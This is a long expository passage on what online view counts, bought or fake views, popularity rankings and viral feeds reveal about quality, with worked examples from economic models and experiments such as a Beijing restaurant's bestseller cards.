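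Promoters may also give their better items more exposure. Wu, Zhou and Chiu (2017), in *Modeling and Quantifying the Forces Driving Online Video Popularity Evolution*, studied the viewing records of a large video service. Among 190 television series that had spread mainly through the service's own recommendations, those that appealed to more of the people who heard of them also got stronger recommendations. If a series appeals to twice as many people and reaches them twice as fast, it gains views four times as fast at first, so the count reflects the promoter's judgement as well as the viewers'.

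### What a threshold is worth

A pull viewer chooses a threshold, β, and watches an item only if its count has reached β when she comes across it. Her payoff is

U = π × (τ − time a good item takes to reach β) − (1 − π) × (τ − time a bad item takes to reach β)

If an item doesn't reach β within its lifetime, its term is zero.

The formula makes sense for a viewer who meets many similar items, each at a random point in its lifetime. If good items reach her threshold after 3 of their 10 days, she watches 70 per cent of the good ones she meets. Dividing U by τ therefore gives her average gain per item. "Waiting" for a count means skipping the items she meets too early, because she never comes back to them.

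### An equilibrium in a very large crowd

A threshold is an equilibrium if it is the best choice for each pull viewer when all the others use it. In a small group, a viewer would also have to consider how her own view affects the others, but Altman and colleagues assume a crowd so large that no single person's choice affects anyone else's payoff. The equilibrium is then called a *Wardrop equilibrium*, after Wardrop's 1952 study of road traffic. In the example, one extra view makes a bad lesson reach any given count about an hour sooner and a good one about a quarter of an hour sooner, so ignoring this effect does little harm.

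Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, examined when this simplification is justified. They studied games in which an option gets worse as more people choose it, and proved that the equilibria approach Wardrop equilibria as the number of players grows and each one matters less. For example, if each driver tosses a coin to choose between two identical roads, the share on each road gets closer to half as the number of drivers grows.

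They also studied a version in which each driver is one whole car but is on the road only with a small probability. The number of cars then stays random no matter how many potential drivers there are, as in real traffic. Video views are more like this version, since a great many people might open a video but each is unlikely to. The theorems don't cover the view-count game, where a crowd attracts people instead of deterring them.

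### What a low count means

Suppose no pull viewers are watching yet. A good lesson gains a view about every 14 minutes, and a bad one about every 58 minutes. Someone who arrives at a random moment is therefore about four times as likely to see a count of 180 if the lesson is bad as if it is good. The likelihood ratio is about 1/4, so the odds that the lesson is good fall from 3 to 2 to about 3 to 8, and the posterior probability is about 0.27.

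The same calculation applies to every count up to 250, so a lesson with 200 views is no more likely to be good than one with 20. Bad lessons stay at low counts longer than good ones do. Above 250, the posterior probability that a lesson is good is 1, because a bad lesson can't pass 250 views unaided.

Altman and colleagues describe the prior divided by the push rate as the pace at which people believe push viewers reach an item. It is easier to understand as the weight that Bayes' rule gives each type of item at a given count. Here the weights are 0.6/100 = 0.006 for good items and 0.4/25 = 0.016 for bad ones, so the probability that the item is good is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.016), or about 0.27.

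The payoff U adds the weights for good lessons and subtracts the weights for bad ones, over all the counts at which the viewer watches. Each count below 250 contributes 0.006 − 0.016 = −0.01, and each count from 250 to 1,000 contributes 0.006. A viewer who watches at every count gets −2.5 + 4.5 = 2. A threshold of β avoids the loss from the counts below it, so her payoff is 2 + 0.01β, up to a maximum of 4.5 at β = 250. Raising the threshold further only makes her miss good lessons.

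### Thresholds that confirm themselves

Suppose pull viewers come across the lesson at a rate of 200 a day and all use a threshold of 100. Once the count reaches 100, a good lesson gains 300 views a day and a bad one 225. The weights become 0.6/300 = 0.0020 for a good lesson and 0.4/225 = 0.0018 for a bad one, so the posterior probability that the lesson is good is about 0.53.

A pull viewer who knows that everyone else uses a threshold of 100 views should use it too, skipping the lesson at 99 views, where the posterior is still 0.27, and watching it at 101. The same reasoning applies to any threshold from 0 to 250, so each one is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 + 0.01 times the threshold.

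Pull viewers know nothing about a lesson's quality, yet the posterior just above the threshold rises when they join. They make a good lesson's count grow three times as fast and a bad one's nine times as fast, so bad lessons no longer linger there and the evidence against the lesson nearly disappears. However many pull viewers there are, this posterior can't exceed the prior of 0.6.

A threshold above 250 views is not an equilibrium. If everyone else waited for 400 views, only good lessons would ever get past 250, so each viewer would do better by watching as soon as the count passed 250.

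The choice of threshold makes a large difference to the viewers' payoffs and to how well the final count indicates quality.

| Common threshold | Average gain per lesson met | Final views, good lesson | Final views, bad lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 2,800 | 1,450 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 2,600 | 650 |
| 250 | 0.45 | 2,500 | 250 |

A viewer who ignored the count and watched everything would also gain 0.20 per lesson, so the count is useless when the threshold is zero. Knowing the quality of every lesson would be worth 0.60.

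Everyone would prefer the threshold of 250, but nobody can bring it about alone. If the others watch from the start, a viewer who waits for 250 views gets a payoff of about 1.94 instead of 2, because the bad lessons now pass 250 too. This resembles Banerjee's herd externality. Altman and colleagues suggest that the crowd may settle on any threshold in the range, depending on how it starts, for example what a group of forerunners does.

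A newcomer must also know which threshold the others are using. Suppose she sees 100 views and thinks their threshold is equally likely to be 50 or 200. Her posterior would be 0.53 if she knew it was 50 and 0.27 if she knew it was 200. Without knowing, her posterior is 0.31, so she should skip. This is below the average of 0.40 because a lesson that pull viewers have not yet joined stays at 100 views for longer, which makes her more likely to find it at that count.

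### The three cases

Let G and B be the push rates of good and bad items, and P the rate at which pull viewers come across items. Altman and colleagues prove that the equilibrium depends on two comparisons of weights, one for counts below the common threshold and one for counts above it. The last column applies this result to the example, with different priors.

| Comparison of weights | Equilibrium thresholds | Priors, if G = 100, B = 25 and P = 200 |
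|---|---|---|
| π/G is at least (1 − π)/B | 0 | 0.8 or more |
| π/G is less than (1 − π)/B, but π/(G + P) is at least (1 − π)/(B + P) | anything from 0 to Bτ | 0.57 to 0.8 |
| π/(G + P) is less than (1 − π)/(B + P) | Bτ only | below 0.57 |

Here Bτ is the most views a bad item can get unaided, which is 250 in the example. In the first case, people are so optimistic that even a low count leaves the item more likely good than bad, so they watch at once. In the second, watching is worthwhile only at counts where the other pull viewers are watching too. In the third, even the arrival of the other pull viewers doesn't make watching worthwhile, so people wait for a count that no bad item can reach.

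With the prior at 0.6, the boundary between the second and third cases depends on the number of pull viewers. The weights above the threshold are equal when

0.6/(100 + P) = 0.4/(25 + P)

which gives P = 125. At 125 or more pull viewers a day, every threshold from 0 to 250 is an equilibrium, and at 124 only 250 is. More pull viewers can therefore make all of them worse off, because they allow the crowd to settle on a threshold as poor as zero.

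An example of the third case has 50 pull viewers a day. If they all watched from the start, the posterior would be 0.43 at every count a bad lesson could reach, which is now up to 750. Each viewer would do better by waiting for 750 views, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But if they all waited for 750, bad lessons would stop at 250 views, and each viewer would do better by starting at 250. If they all waited for 250, no viewer would gain by choosing a different count.

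### Is there "no incentive" to watch?

Altman and colleagues write that in the third case "there is no incentive in accessing the content", but their payoff formula contradicts this. With a threshold of 250, a viewer watches no bad lessons and sees every good one that she meets after day 2.5, so her payoff is 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, the same as in the best equilibrium of the second case. Even with a prior of 0.1, her payoff would be 0.75, compared with zero for someone who never watched.

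The comment is true only if good and bad lessons get push views at the same rate. Both then reach the threshold on the last day, when there is no time left to benefit. The comment is also true of any single lesson whose count is still below 250, which may be what they meant. The mistake matters because the count works best in the third case. Altman and colleagues repeated the comment when they presented a shorter version at a workshop in 2013.

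### A limited pool of push viewers

In the next version, the promoter has a fixed pool of people to reach, so push views slow down as the pool empties. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 people, who watch at a rate of a tenth of those remaining per day if the lesson is good and a fortieth if it is bad. Push views start at 100 a day for a good lesson and 25 for a bad one, as before, but after ten days the good lesson has about 632 views and the bad one about 221.

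While only push viewers are watching, the evidence is unchanged, because at any given count the same number of people remain in the pool for either type of lesson. The good one still gains views four times as fast, and the posterior is still 0.27. But pull viewers now have more influence on later growth. Suppose 100 of them come across the lesson each day. With steady push views, 250 would be the only equilibrium threshold. With the shrinking pool, if they join at 200 views, a good lesson gains 80 + 100 = 180 views a day and a bad one 20 + 100 = 120. The posterior is then exactly one half, so every threshold from 200 to 221 is an equilibrium.

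Altman and colleagues prove a theorem for the case in which pull viewers arrive at least as fast as a good item's first push viewers. As in the simpler version, the equilibrium threshold may be zero, the highest count a bad item can reach, or a range. Here it may also be a single number between zero and that highest count. They also note that if the pool is small, the count may never reach the threshold. In the example, if pull viewers waited for 700 views, even good lessons would stop at 632.

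### Viewers who prefer items that are growing

Pull viewers may want something current, such as a news story or a new song. In another version of the game, they watch only while the view count is growing faster than some minimum rate, so an item's useful life depends on its audience.

Growth can be a better sign of quality than the count. In the example with the pool of 1,000, someone who insists on at least 30 new views a day will see only good lessons until pull viewers join, because bad ones start at 25 a day. A lower minimum may favor bad lessons. Suppose the minimum is 20 views a day, and 10 of those come from pull viewers who watch from the start. By the formula of Altman and colleagues, a good lesson then stays fresh for 23 days and a bad one for 37, because the bad lesson uses up its pool more slowly.

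They conclude that a preference for growing items doesn't change which kinds of equilibrium can occur. Their theorem is hard to apply, though, because it assumes that pull viewers arrive at least as fast as push viewers ever do and that the minimum growth rate is higher than the pull rate. Under these assumptions, push viewers alone could never make an item grow fast enough, so nobody would want to watch unless pull viewers were already watching.

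Viewers might also multiply the count by its growth rate, which favours items that are both popular and growing. For steady push views, Altman and colleagues say that the earlier results hold if each rate is replaced by its square. This is correct below the threshold, where a low product is even stronger evidence of a bad lesson because good lessons now pass through low values 16 times as fast as bad ones.

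Above the threshold, the substitution omits the cross term. Once pull viewers join, the product for a good lesson grows by (100 + 200)², or 90,000, a day, but adding the separate squares gives only 50,000. With the separate squares, the posterior above the threshold is 0.55, so a viewer who expects others to use a threshold of zero does best to use it too. With the correct figures, the posterior is 0.46, and the viewer does better by waiting.

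### Advance information and the jump

In the last version of the game, pull viewers know the total that the product of view count and growth rate will add up to between now and the end of the item's life. Altman and colleagues find that the set of equilibria then changes abruptly at a critical pull rate. Only the lowest and highest thresholds are possible below that rate, but a whole range may be possible above it. They call this a phase transition, the term physicists use for sudden changes such as freezing.

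The critical rate is the same as in the simple model, 125 a day in the example. The jump therefore already occurs when people see only the count, although in that case the highest threshold is the only equilibrium below the critical rate.

The proof for this version is doubtful because it treats the forecast figure as if it rose with time, like a view count. The figure falls as the item ages, because less growth remains. The result for people who see only the count doesn't depend on this step.

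### What the model leaves out

The most restrictive assumption is that nobody knows how old the item is. A bad lesson gets one view an hour, so someone who could see that the lesson had four views an hour after upload would put the chance that it is good at about 94 per cent. YouTube shows the upload date beside the count, as Richier, Altman and colleagues (2014) note in *Modelling View-count Dynamics in YouTube*.

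A real viewer, however, wouldn't know the push rates. A hundred views a day may be a lot for a lesson on an obscure valve and very few for one on fixing a tap. She can use the date to work out how fast the count has grown, but she still has to know how many people came across the lesson, as in the earlier examples with audiences of unknown size.

The model also assumes that views arrive smoothly, with no randomness. This assumption matters little for the lesson in the example. If views arrive at random at the same average rates, a few bad lessons get more than 250 views by luck. The posterior then rises above one half at about 255 views and reaches 95 per cent at about 283, instead of jumping to 1 at 250. The range of self-confirming thresholds is almost the same.

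Chance matters much more for a lesson with a hundredth of the traffic. A bad one gets 2.5 views on average in its lifetime, so in the smooth model three views prove that a lesson is good. With random arrivals, the posterior probability that the lesson is good is 45 per cent at two views, 60 per cent at three and 89 per cent at five.

Viewers also can't come back later. If a viewer could return on the tenth day while the others kept to a threshold of 250, she would watch every good lesson and no bad ones, and would gain 0.60 per lesson instead of 0.45. But someone with a leaking tap is unlikely to wait that long.

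### Evidence from real view counts

Richier and colleagues fitted growth curves to the daily view counts of about 80,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos. For 89 per cent of the videos, at least one curve matched the history with an average error below 5 per cent. Steady growth from start to finish was so rare that they dropped it from the analysis. About 37 per cent of the videos followed a curve that rises quickly, levels off and then keeps growing at a constant rate. Altman and colleagues expect this shape when a limited pool of push viewers gives way to pull viewers.

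Almost as many videos, 36 per cent, followed an S-shaped curve with steady growth added. Richier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that viewers were passing the videos on. The threshold model excludes this kind of feedback. The feedback seems to have been strongest among educational videos, nearly three-quarters of which followed one of the S-shaped curves. Wu and colleagues likewise classed 112 of the 302 television series they studied as spreading mainly by word of mouth.

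None of this tests whether pull viewers use thresholds. If they shared a threshold, many videos would suddenly speed up at about the same count. In the example, a good lesson would go from 100 views a day to 300. The curves that Richier and colleagues fitted have no such jump, and in the quick-then-steady curve the constant stream of views begins on the first day. The good fit is easier to reconcile with a threshold of zero or no threshold. An average error of 5 per cent could still hide a jump at a low count.

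The closest laboratory evidence is the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues. Participants' willingness to invest rose gradually with the count, without the sharp change that a common threshold would produce. Unlike pull viewers, though, the participants had hints of their own.

Altman and colleagues planned to study how a crowd would move towards one of the many possible equilibria, and to compare this with real view counts. They warned that the crowd might not settle, since earlier work by Granovetter and Roland Soong had shown that the behaviour of people who follow thresholds can cycle or become chaotic.

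Later papers by members of the group study the people who post content. De Pellegrini, Reiffers and Altman (2013), in *Differential Games of Competition in Online Content Diffusion*, model creators who pay a platform to speed up their views, and find that a creator always has an optimal strategy that switches between maximum promotion and none. Lebeau, Touati and colleagues (2016) model creators who choose which social network to post on. Neither paper returns to how pull viewers choose a threshold.

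## Counts raised by promotion, fake views and rankings

In the last section's example, a threshold of 250 views protects pull viewers because a bad lesson can't get more than 250 views on its own. Its plumber can push the count past 250 by buying views. Bots and a site's own ranking can also raise a count without any approval from people who know the quality.

Suppose every plumber buys 100 views on the day he uploads a lesson. A bad lesson then ends its ten days with 350 views instead of 250. A good lesson passes 350 after two and a half days, which is when it would have passed 250 without the bought views, so pull viewers who raise their threshold from 250 to 350 lose nothing. If only some plumbers buy views and nobody can tell which, viewers who insist on 350 skip every good lesson without bought views for an extra day.

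### Views that a plumber buys

According to Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics*, the public count on a YouTube video includes both people who chose it and people who saw it as an ad. A viewer who knows how many views came from ads can subtract them. If 37 of a hundred people chose the plumbing lesson and the plumber bought 50 views, the count is 87, but a viewer who knows about the 50 can recover the 37, so the likelihood ratio is still 10.8.

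She usually knows only roughly how many views were bought. Suppose plumbers buy 50 views on average, for good and bad lessons alike, and the number follows a bell curve. The table shows what she can then infer about a lesson's quality from a count of 87.

| Standard deviation of bought views | Likelihood ratio | Chance the lesson is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 75% |
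| 10 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 53% |

Informed viewers add only ten views to a good lesson's count, so an uncertainty of ten in the number of bought views hides most of the evidence, whatever the average number of bought views is.

Advertising the lesson differs from buying views if the people who see the advertisement then decide whether to watch, because the informed among them still skip a bad lesson. The extra exposures therefore add evidence, as long as the woman knows how many there were.

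A plumber may have to buy views even if they mislead nobody. If viewers expect about 50 bought views, a good lesson with only 37 genuine views looks far worse than a typical bad one with 77 in total. Firms in Caminal and Vives's model cut their prices for the same reason.

### When buying is a sign of quality

Buying promotion can also be evidence of quality, if only good items earn back its cost. The economist Phillip Nelson made this argument about advertising in the 1970s. Suppose a £50 campaign brings a hundred people to a plumber's lesson. A fifth of them subscribe to his channel if the lesson is good and a twentieth if it is bad, and each subscriber is worth £4 to him. The campaign earns £80 for a good lesson and £20 for a bad one, so a plumber buys it only if his lesson is good.

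If viewers realise this, they will start to follow promoted lessons, which makes promotion more attractive to everyone. Suppose each follower earns the plumber 2p in advertising revenue, whether the lesson is good or bad. With 1,000 followers, promoting a bad lesson still loses £10. With more than 1,500, it makes a profit, so plumbers with good and bad lessons both buy promotion, and it is no longer evidence of quality. With 5,000 followers, a campaign would have to cost between £120 and £180 to be worth buying for a good lesson but not for a bad one.

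So viewers need to know that a lesson was promoted and roughly what the promotion cost, and they can't learn either from a count that combines bought views with the rest. A good lesson must also bring the plumber income later, which is doubtful if most of his viewers have one leaking tap and never come back.

Buying views can even be a sign that a lesson is bad. Suppose 200 pull viewers a day will watch a lesson only if it has at least 250 views, and they don't suspect that anyone buys views. A good lesson reaches 250 in two and a half days without buying any, so buying 250 at the start brings it 500 more pull viewers, worth £10. A bad lesson would otherwise get no pull viewers, so buying brings it 2,000, worth £40. If 250 views cost £20, only plumbers with bad lessons will buy them.

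### What platforms count as a view

How well a view count indicates quality also depends on how long someone must watch before the platform adds a view. If the threshold is low, informed people who reject an item may still add to its count before they stop watching.

Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame in every format. A video gets a view if it starts playing when someone rests their cursor on its thumbnail, and a Short (a brief vertical video) gets one as soon as it starts in the feed. Just seeing a thumbnail doesn't count. The older, stricter measure remains as the "engaged view", which requires a click or watching past the first few seconds. YouTube still uses it to decide which views earn money and for most of its analytics.

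YouTube had already applied this rule to Shorts, counting every start and replay since 31 March 2025, with no minimum watch time. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* notes that the August change raises public view counts but not payments. The change isn't retroactive, so an older video's count mixes two definitions, and fewer people may have chosen a new video with the same count.

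An informed person who recognises a bad plumber and swipes away now adds a view to his Short, just as a satisfied viewer does. Suppose a lesson starts automatically in some share of exposures, and in the rest people decide as before, watching a good lesson 37 per cent of the time and a bad one 27 per cent. The last column gives the number of exposures a good lesson needs for the probability that it is good, inferred from its views, to rise from 50 to 95 per cent.

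| Exposures in which the video starts by itself | Counted rate, good lesson | Counted rate, bad lesson | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 27% | 126 |
| half | 68.5% | 63.5% | 544 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 92.7% | about 3,900 |
| all | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

In a feed where every video plays automatically, the view count measures only exposure. It can still be indirect evidence of quality if the platform shows a video to more people because earlier viewers kept watching.

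Other platforms use similar definitions, at least in the figures they give to creators and advertisers. Meta's *Instagram Media Insights*, a guide for software developers, defines views as the number of times a post has played. Account owners can also see a skip rate, the percentage of a reel's first plays that people abandoned within three seconds, which is close to the number of skips that viewers would like to know. For advertisers, TikTok counts a video view when the video starts to play, excluding replays, and separately reports how many people watched for at least six seconds.

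Advertisements can add views that people didn't choose. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, unskippable advertisements now add to the public view count, whereas previously only skippable ones did.

### Fake viewers

A bot's view has the same effect on a count as a video that starts by itself, because it appears whether the item is good or bad. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, worked out what happens when some of the people whom others follow are fake. They start from the simple binary model, in which everyone has a weak hint about quality and sees all earlier choices in order. Each person may be a fake who always watches, and everyone knows how common fakes are but not who they are.

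Suppose hints are right 70 per cent of the time and one person in ten is a fake who always watches. If everyone else acts on their hint, a person watches a good item with probability 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.37. The likelihood ratio of a view is therefore 1.97, compared with 2.33 without fakes. The likelihood ratio of a skip is still 3/7, because fakes never skip.

This asymmetry matters even if fakes are extremely rare. Suppose Ann watches, and Bob and Carol skip. Without fakes, Ann's view cancels one of the skips, so Dan follows his own hint. If there is any chance that Ann was a fake, her view doesn't fully cancel a skip. Even with a favourable hint, Dan then thinks the content is slightly more likely to be bad than good. He therefore skips whatever his hint is, and so does everyone after him.

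The next table, calculated from the formulas of Poojary and Berry, shows how often the crowd ends up watching an item for good.

| Share of fakes | Crowd ends up watching a bad item | Crowd ends up watching a good item |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16% | 84% |
| just above zero | 14% | 75% |
| 10% | 22% | 79% |
| just below 31.4% | 37% | 85% |
| just above 31.4% | 21% | 76% |
| just below 48.1% | 36% | 84% |
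| just above 48.1% | 25% | 77% |
| close to 100% | 34% | 80% |

The chance of a wrong herd rises and falls as the share of fakes grows. When fakes make up less than about 2.3 per cent of the line, the crowd is less likely to watch a bad item than if there were none. Above that, and up to 31.4 per cent, fakes make it more likely. At 31.4 per cent, two views in a row are no longer enough to outweigh an unfavourable hint. Three are needed, so the chance of a wrong herd falls from 37 to 21 per cent. It drops again at 48.1 per cent, when four are needed, and there are many smaller drops in between.

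Fake viewers also harm good items. When one viewer in ten is fake, the crowd ends up ignoring a good item 21 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent with no fakes. Even when nearly all viewers are fake, the crowd still learns something, because a long run of views without a skip is more likely for a good item.

Each person is right to allow for fake views, but doing so can make the crowd choose worse. With one fake in ten and an even prior, a crowd that correctly discounts views makes the wrong choice about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent if everyone treated all views as genuine. People who discount views start skipping as a herd sooner, so fewer of them act on their own hints, which is another example of Banerjee's herd externality.

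A rival might also send in fakes who always skip. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, added them to the model and found that they make a herd on a bad item less likely for most shares of fakes who always watch. The effect can be small. If a tenth of the line always watches and another tenth always skips, the crowd ends up watching a bad item 21 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent without the fakes who skip. Views and skips are then equally strong evidence again, since either may be fake.

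These models assume that people see the skips. A promoter's fakes are more effective on a site that shows only views, because viewers can't see skips, the one kind of evidence he can't fake. The models also assume that everyone knows the share of fakes. A real viewer has to guess it, so she should treat modest differences between counts as almost no evidence of quality.

Platforms and governments try to limit fake views. YouTube checks views over time, may slow or freeze a video's view count during these checks, and discards what it calls low-quality playbacks, such as one person streaming the same video in several windows.

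In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has banned the trade in "fake indicators of social media influence" since October 2024. Its rule covers views, followers and likes that don't reflect a real person's activity, such as those from bots or hijacked accounts. Selling or buying them breaks the rule if the person knew or should have known that they were fake and they misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. The Commission had already used its general powers against this trade, including in a 2019 settlement with Devumi, a company that sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes. The ban doesn't cover ordinary advertisements shown to real people, so viewers still have to allow for their effect on view counts.

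### Rankings that reward popularity

Many sites put popular items at the top of the page, where more people see them and they become even more popular. Stoddard's method of correcting for position can recover an item's appeal after the fact, but it also matters whether such a ranking tends to put the best items first.

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, model a site that uses popularity as a proxy for quality. Every visitor can judge quality but only has time to look at a few items, and chooses the best of them. The site decides how strongly to favour popular items when choosing what to show each visitor.

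If the site ignores popularity when it picks items, showing each visitor two is enough for popularity to eventually match quality. The best item wins every comparison it appears in, so it becomes the most popular, followed by the second best, and so on. But visitors often see only mediocre items.

Mild favouritism towards higher-ranked items can prevent the best one from ever reaching the top. Suppose there are ten lessons, and each visitor looks at two and chooses the better one. The two are drawn with weights inversely proportional to rank, so first place gets twice the weight of second. By luck, the second-best lesson is in first place and the best is in second. A visitor sees the leader 59 per cent of the time, the best lesson 35 per cent of the time, and both 16 per cent of the time. She chooses the best lesson whenever she sees it, but she sees the leader without it 43 per cent of the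 time and chooses the leader then, so the leader stays ahead for ever.

In this example, visitors who look at three lessons would eventually correct the order. With 50 lessons they would have to look at four. Gaeta and colleagues prove that under mild favouritism the number of items visitors must look at grows with the size of the catalogue. Under strong favouritism a small number is enough for a catalogue of any size, but the best item then takes almost the whole market. They also find that wrong orders are common even when all items start equal, and that these mistakes affect the top few items first. A high rank on such a site is therefore good evidence that an item is among the best, but weak evidence that it is better than the one below it.

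People who just choose the most popular item make this worse. Suppose a site has 20 lessons and ignores popularity when showing them, and most visitors compare two and choose the better one. The best lesson gets 10 per cent of these visitors' choices and the second best gets 9.5 per cent. If more than about one visitor in 200 picks the most popular lesson instead, the second-best lesson can stay in first place indefinitely.

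### Why a rare kind of item can come out on top

Informed viewers also raise the count of each good item more when there are fewer good items. Suppose a hundred people each choose one of 20 lessons. Ten know which lessons are good and choose only among those. The other 90 choose at random, which gives every lesson 4.5 views on average. If two lessons are good, the informed viewers add an average of five views to each, more than doubling its count. If 18 are good, they add about half a view to each.

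A popularity ranking magnifies this difference. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) shows that a kind of item can attract more clicks in total when there are few items of that kind than when there are many. This can happen when some people seek out that kind, others seek out another kind, and the rest click on whatever is near the top. Supporters of the kind with few items concentrate their clicks on those items, which rise to the top and pick up the clicks of people with no preference.

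They tested this on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, then chose one of 20 buttons labelled as photos of cats or dogs. The dog photos started at the bottom of the list. For half the groups the list stayed in its original order, and for the other half the most clicked photos moved to the top.

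| Dog photos out of 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, popularity order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

With the popularity order, three dog photos together got more clicks than 17 did. The dog photos' share of clicks was highest with eight, although the theory predicts a peak at three. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the group shown eight contained more dog people than the others. When they simulated groups with the same mix of people, using behaviour estimated from the experiment, the share rose steadily from 47 per cent with 17 dog photos to 75 per cent with three. The simulations are useful support because each combination had only one group of about a hundred people, and a group's early clicks can influence all the later ones. The researchers also estimated that moving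 up one place made a photo 1.22 times as likely to get a click, which makes the top photo about 44 times as likely to get a click as a similar one at the bottom of the list.

The effect helps viewers if the rare items are good and the people who seek them out are informed, but it works just as well for a few false news stories with a devoted following. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some unreliable news sources could increase the total traffic to the ones that remain.

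### How much a feed should favour shared stories

A news feed can mislead its users even if they are all rational and want to spread the truth. In *Learning from Viral Content*, Dasaratha and He (2022) model users who each post one story about a yes-or-no question, see a feed of earlier stories and share some of them. Each story is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With a probability called the *virality weight*, the feed picks a story in proportion to its popularity, meaning how often people have posted and shared it. Otherwise it picks one at random. Users know how the feed works, but they don't see how popular each story is.

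In the paper's main example, 55 per cent of stories are true, and each user sees seven and shares three. When the virality weight is low, users do best by sharing stories from whichever side has the majority in their feed. A moderate weight then helps, because a widely shared story reflects the judgement of many people. By the paper's formula, true stories end up with about 63 per cent of all popularity at a weight of 0.3, and about 78 per cent at 0.6.

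When the weight is about 0.76, a second outcome suddenly appears, in which false stories dominate. The case where the weight is 1 and users still follow the majority in their feeds shows how this outcome sustains itself.

1. Suppose false stories got ahead early, and true ones have only 20 per cent of all popularity.
2. A feed of seven stories then has a true majority only about 3 per cent of the time, so nearly everyone shares false stories.
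3. Each user adds four units of popularity, one for their own story and three for the stories they share. On average only 0.65 of these goes to true stories, 0.55 from the user's own story and 0.10 from the shares.
4. That is 16 per cent of the new popularity, so the true stories' share falls further, until it settles at about 15 per cent.

If true stories had got ahead instead, their share would have settled at about 88 per cent. Users can't tell which has happened. Rational users allow for the danger by relying more on their own story, but this doesn't remove it. In simulations with a weight of 1, false stories were ahead after 40,000 users in 36 per cent of runs when the feed showed six stories, and in 28 per cent when it showed eight or ten.

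Dasaratha and He find that false stories can take over at a lower virality weight if individual stories are less reliable, feeds are longer or people share more. Labelling the popular stories doesn't solve the problem. In a version of the model where users see a viral feed and a random feed side by side, false stories can still take over if the viral feed is long enough.

Their remedy is to change the weight over time. The feed shows random stories until true ones are almost certainly ahead, and only then favours popular ones. This leads to the 88 per cent outcome nearly every time, and the platform doesn't need to know which stories are true. So popularity is more trustworthy on a site that gives new items a fair chance to be seen before ranking them.

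### Creators who respond to the ranking

All these models treat the items as fixed, but creators adapt to what a platform rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study creators who can raise engagement, such as clicks or watch time, either by improving their content or by using tricks that take less effort but make it worse for viewers. The platform recommends whatever gets the most engagement, and viewers skip content that would leave them worse off than watching nothing.

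In equilibrium, better content tends to contain more tricks, because viewers will put up with more of them if the content is good enough to make up for it. Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Twitter. An exaggerated title therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a lesson is bad.

Tricks can still cancel most of the benefit that viewers get from quality. Suppose engagement is quality plus tricks, and a viewer's benefit is quality minus tricks. A lesson with 3 units of each has an engagement of 6 and a benefit of 0. A lesson with 2 units of quality and no tricks has an engagement of 2 and a benefit of 2. A platform that recommends by engagement picks the first, so viewers gain nothing, whereas picking at random would give them a benefit of 1 on average. Immorlica and colleagues prove that recommending by engagement can also leave viewers worse off than random recommendation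 when creators choose their content in response.

They also find that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators who use fewer tricks have less need to make up for them with quality. Crackdowns on clickbait could therefore leave viewers with fewer tricks but possibly worse lessons.

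## What happens when real audiences see popularity figures

A viewer should trust a view count only to the extent that informed people helped raise it. But real people may follow counts for reasons other than judging quality, either because they want to conform or because they notice whatever a site displays. Even when people draw sensible conclusions from a count, acting on them may push the wrong items to the top. Researchers have run experiments on both problems with restaurant diners, brides, readers of science news and teenagers choosing songs.

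### Learning from what other diners ordered

Cai and colleagues ran the restaurant experiment described earlier at nine Beijing branches of a Sichuan chain in October 2006. Randomly chosen tables had a card listing the branch's bestsellers from the week before in five branches, and a card listing five sample dishes in the other four. Three of the sample dishes were the branch's top sellers but weren't labeled as such.

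At tables without a card, a party ordered any given bestseller about 16 per cent of the time. The bestseller card raised this by about two percentage points, or 13 per cent. The sample card raised orders of the dishes on it by about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. These two estimates are close, given that each has a margin of error of more than a point either way. But after using the previous week's orders to adjust for differences between tables, Cai and colleagues estimated that the bestseller card raised orders by about three points, or 18 per cent, and the sample card by only 0.2 points. Most of the extra orders therefore seem to have come from diners learning that a dish was popular. Their published range for the bestseller card's effect is 13 to 20 per cent. Some diners may have suspected the restaurant of inventing the ranking, so a ranking that everyone trusted might have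 a larger effect.

The restaurant also surveyed the person who paid the bill at about a fifth of the tables. In the branches with bestseller cards, 63 per cent of those surveyed had eaten at the chain at least six times. These regulars know more about the dishes, so they should learn less from a ranking, and the card did affect their orders slightly less. But the difference was only 0.4 points, and it was statistically significant only when Cai and colleagues set the cut-off for regulars at six visits. The person who paid may not have chosen the food, which would make any difference harder to detect.

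In a field experiment, Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres (2022), *The influence of food recommendations*, found that "most popular" was the only recommendation label that significantly increased demand, and only among people from outside the region. This is what we would expect if locals already know the food and uninformed people rely more on popularity.

The bestseller card also seems to have left diners happier. Those who had it were eight or nine percentage points more likely to call themselves very satisfied, a rating that about a third of all diners gave. The sample card made no significant difference. Cai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bestseller card led diners to better dishes or just made choosing easier.

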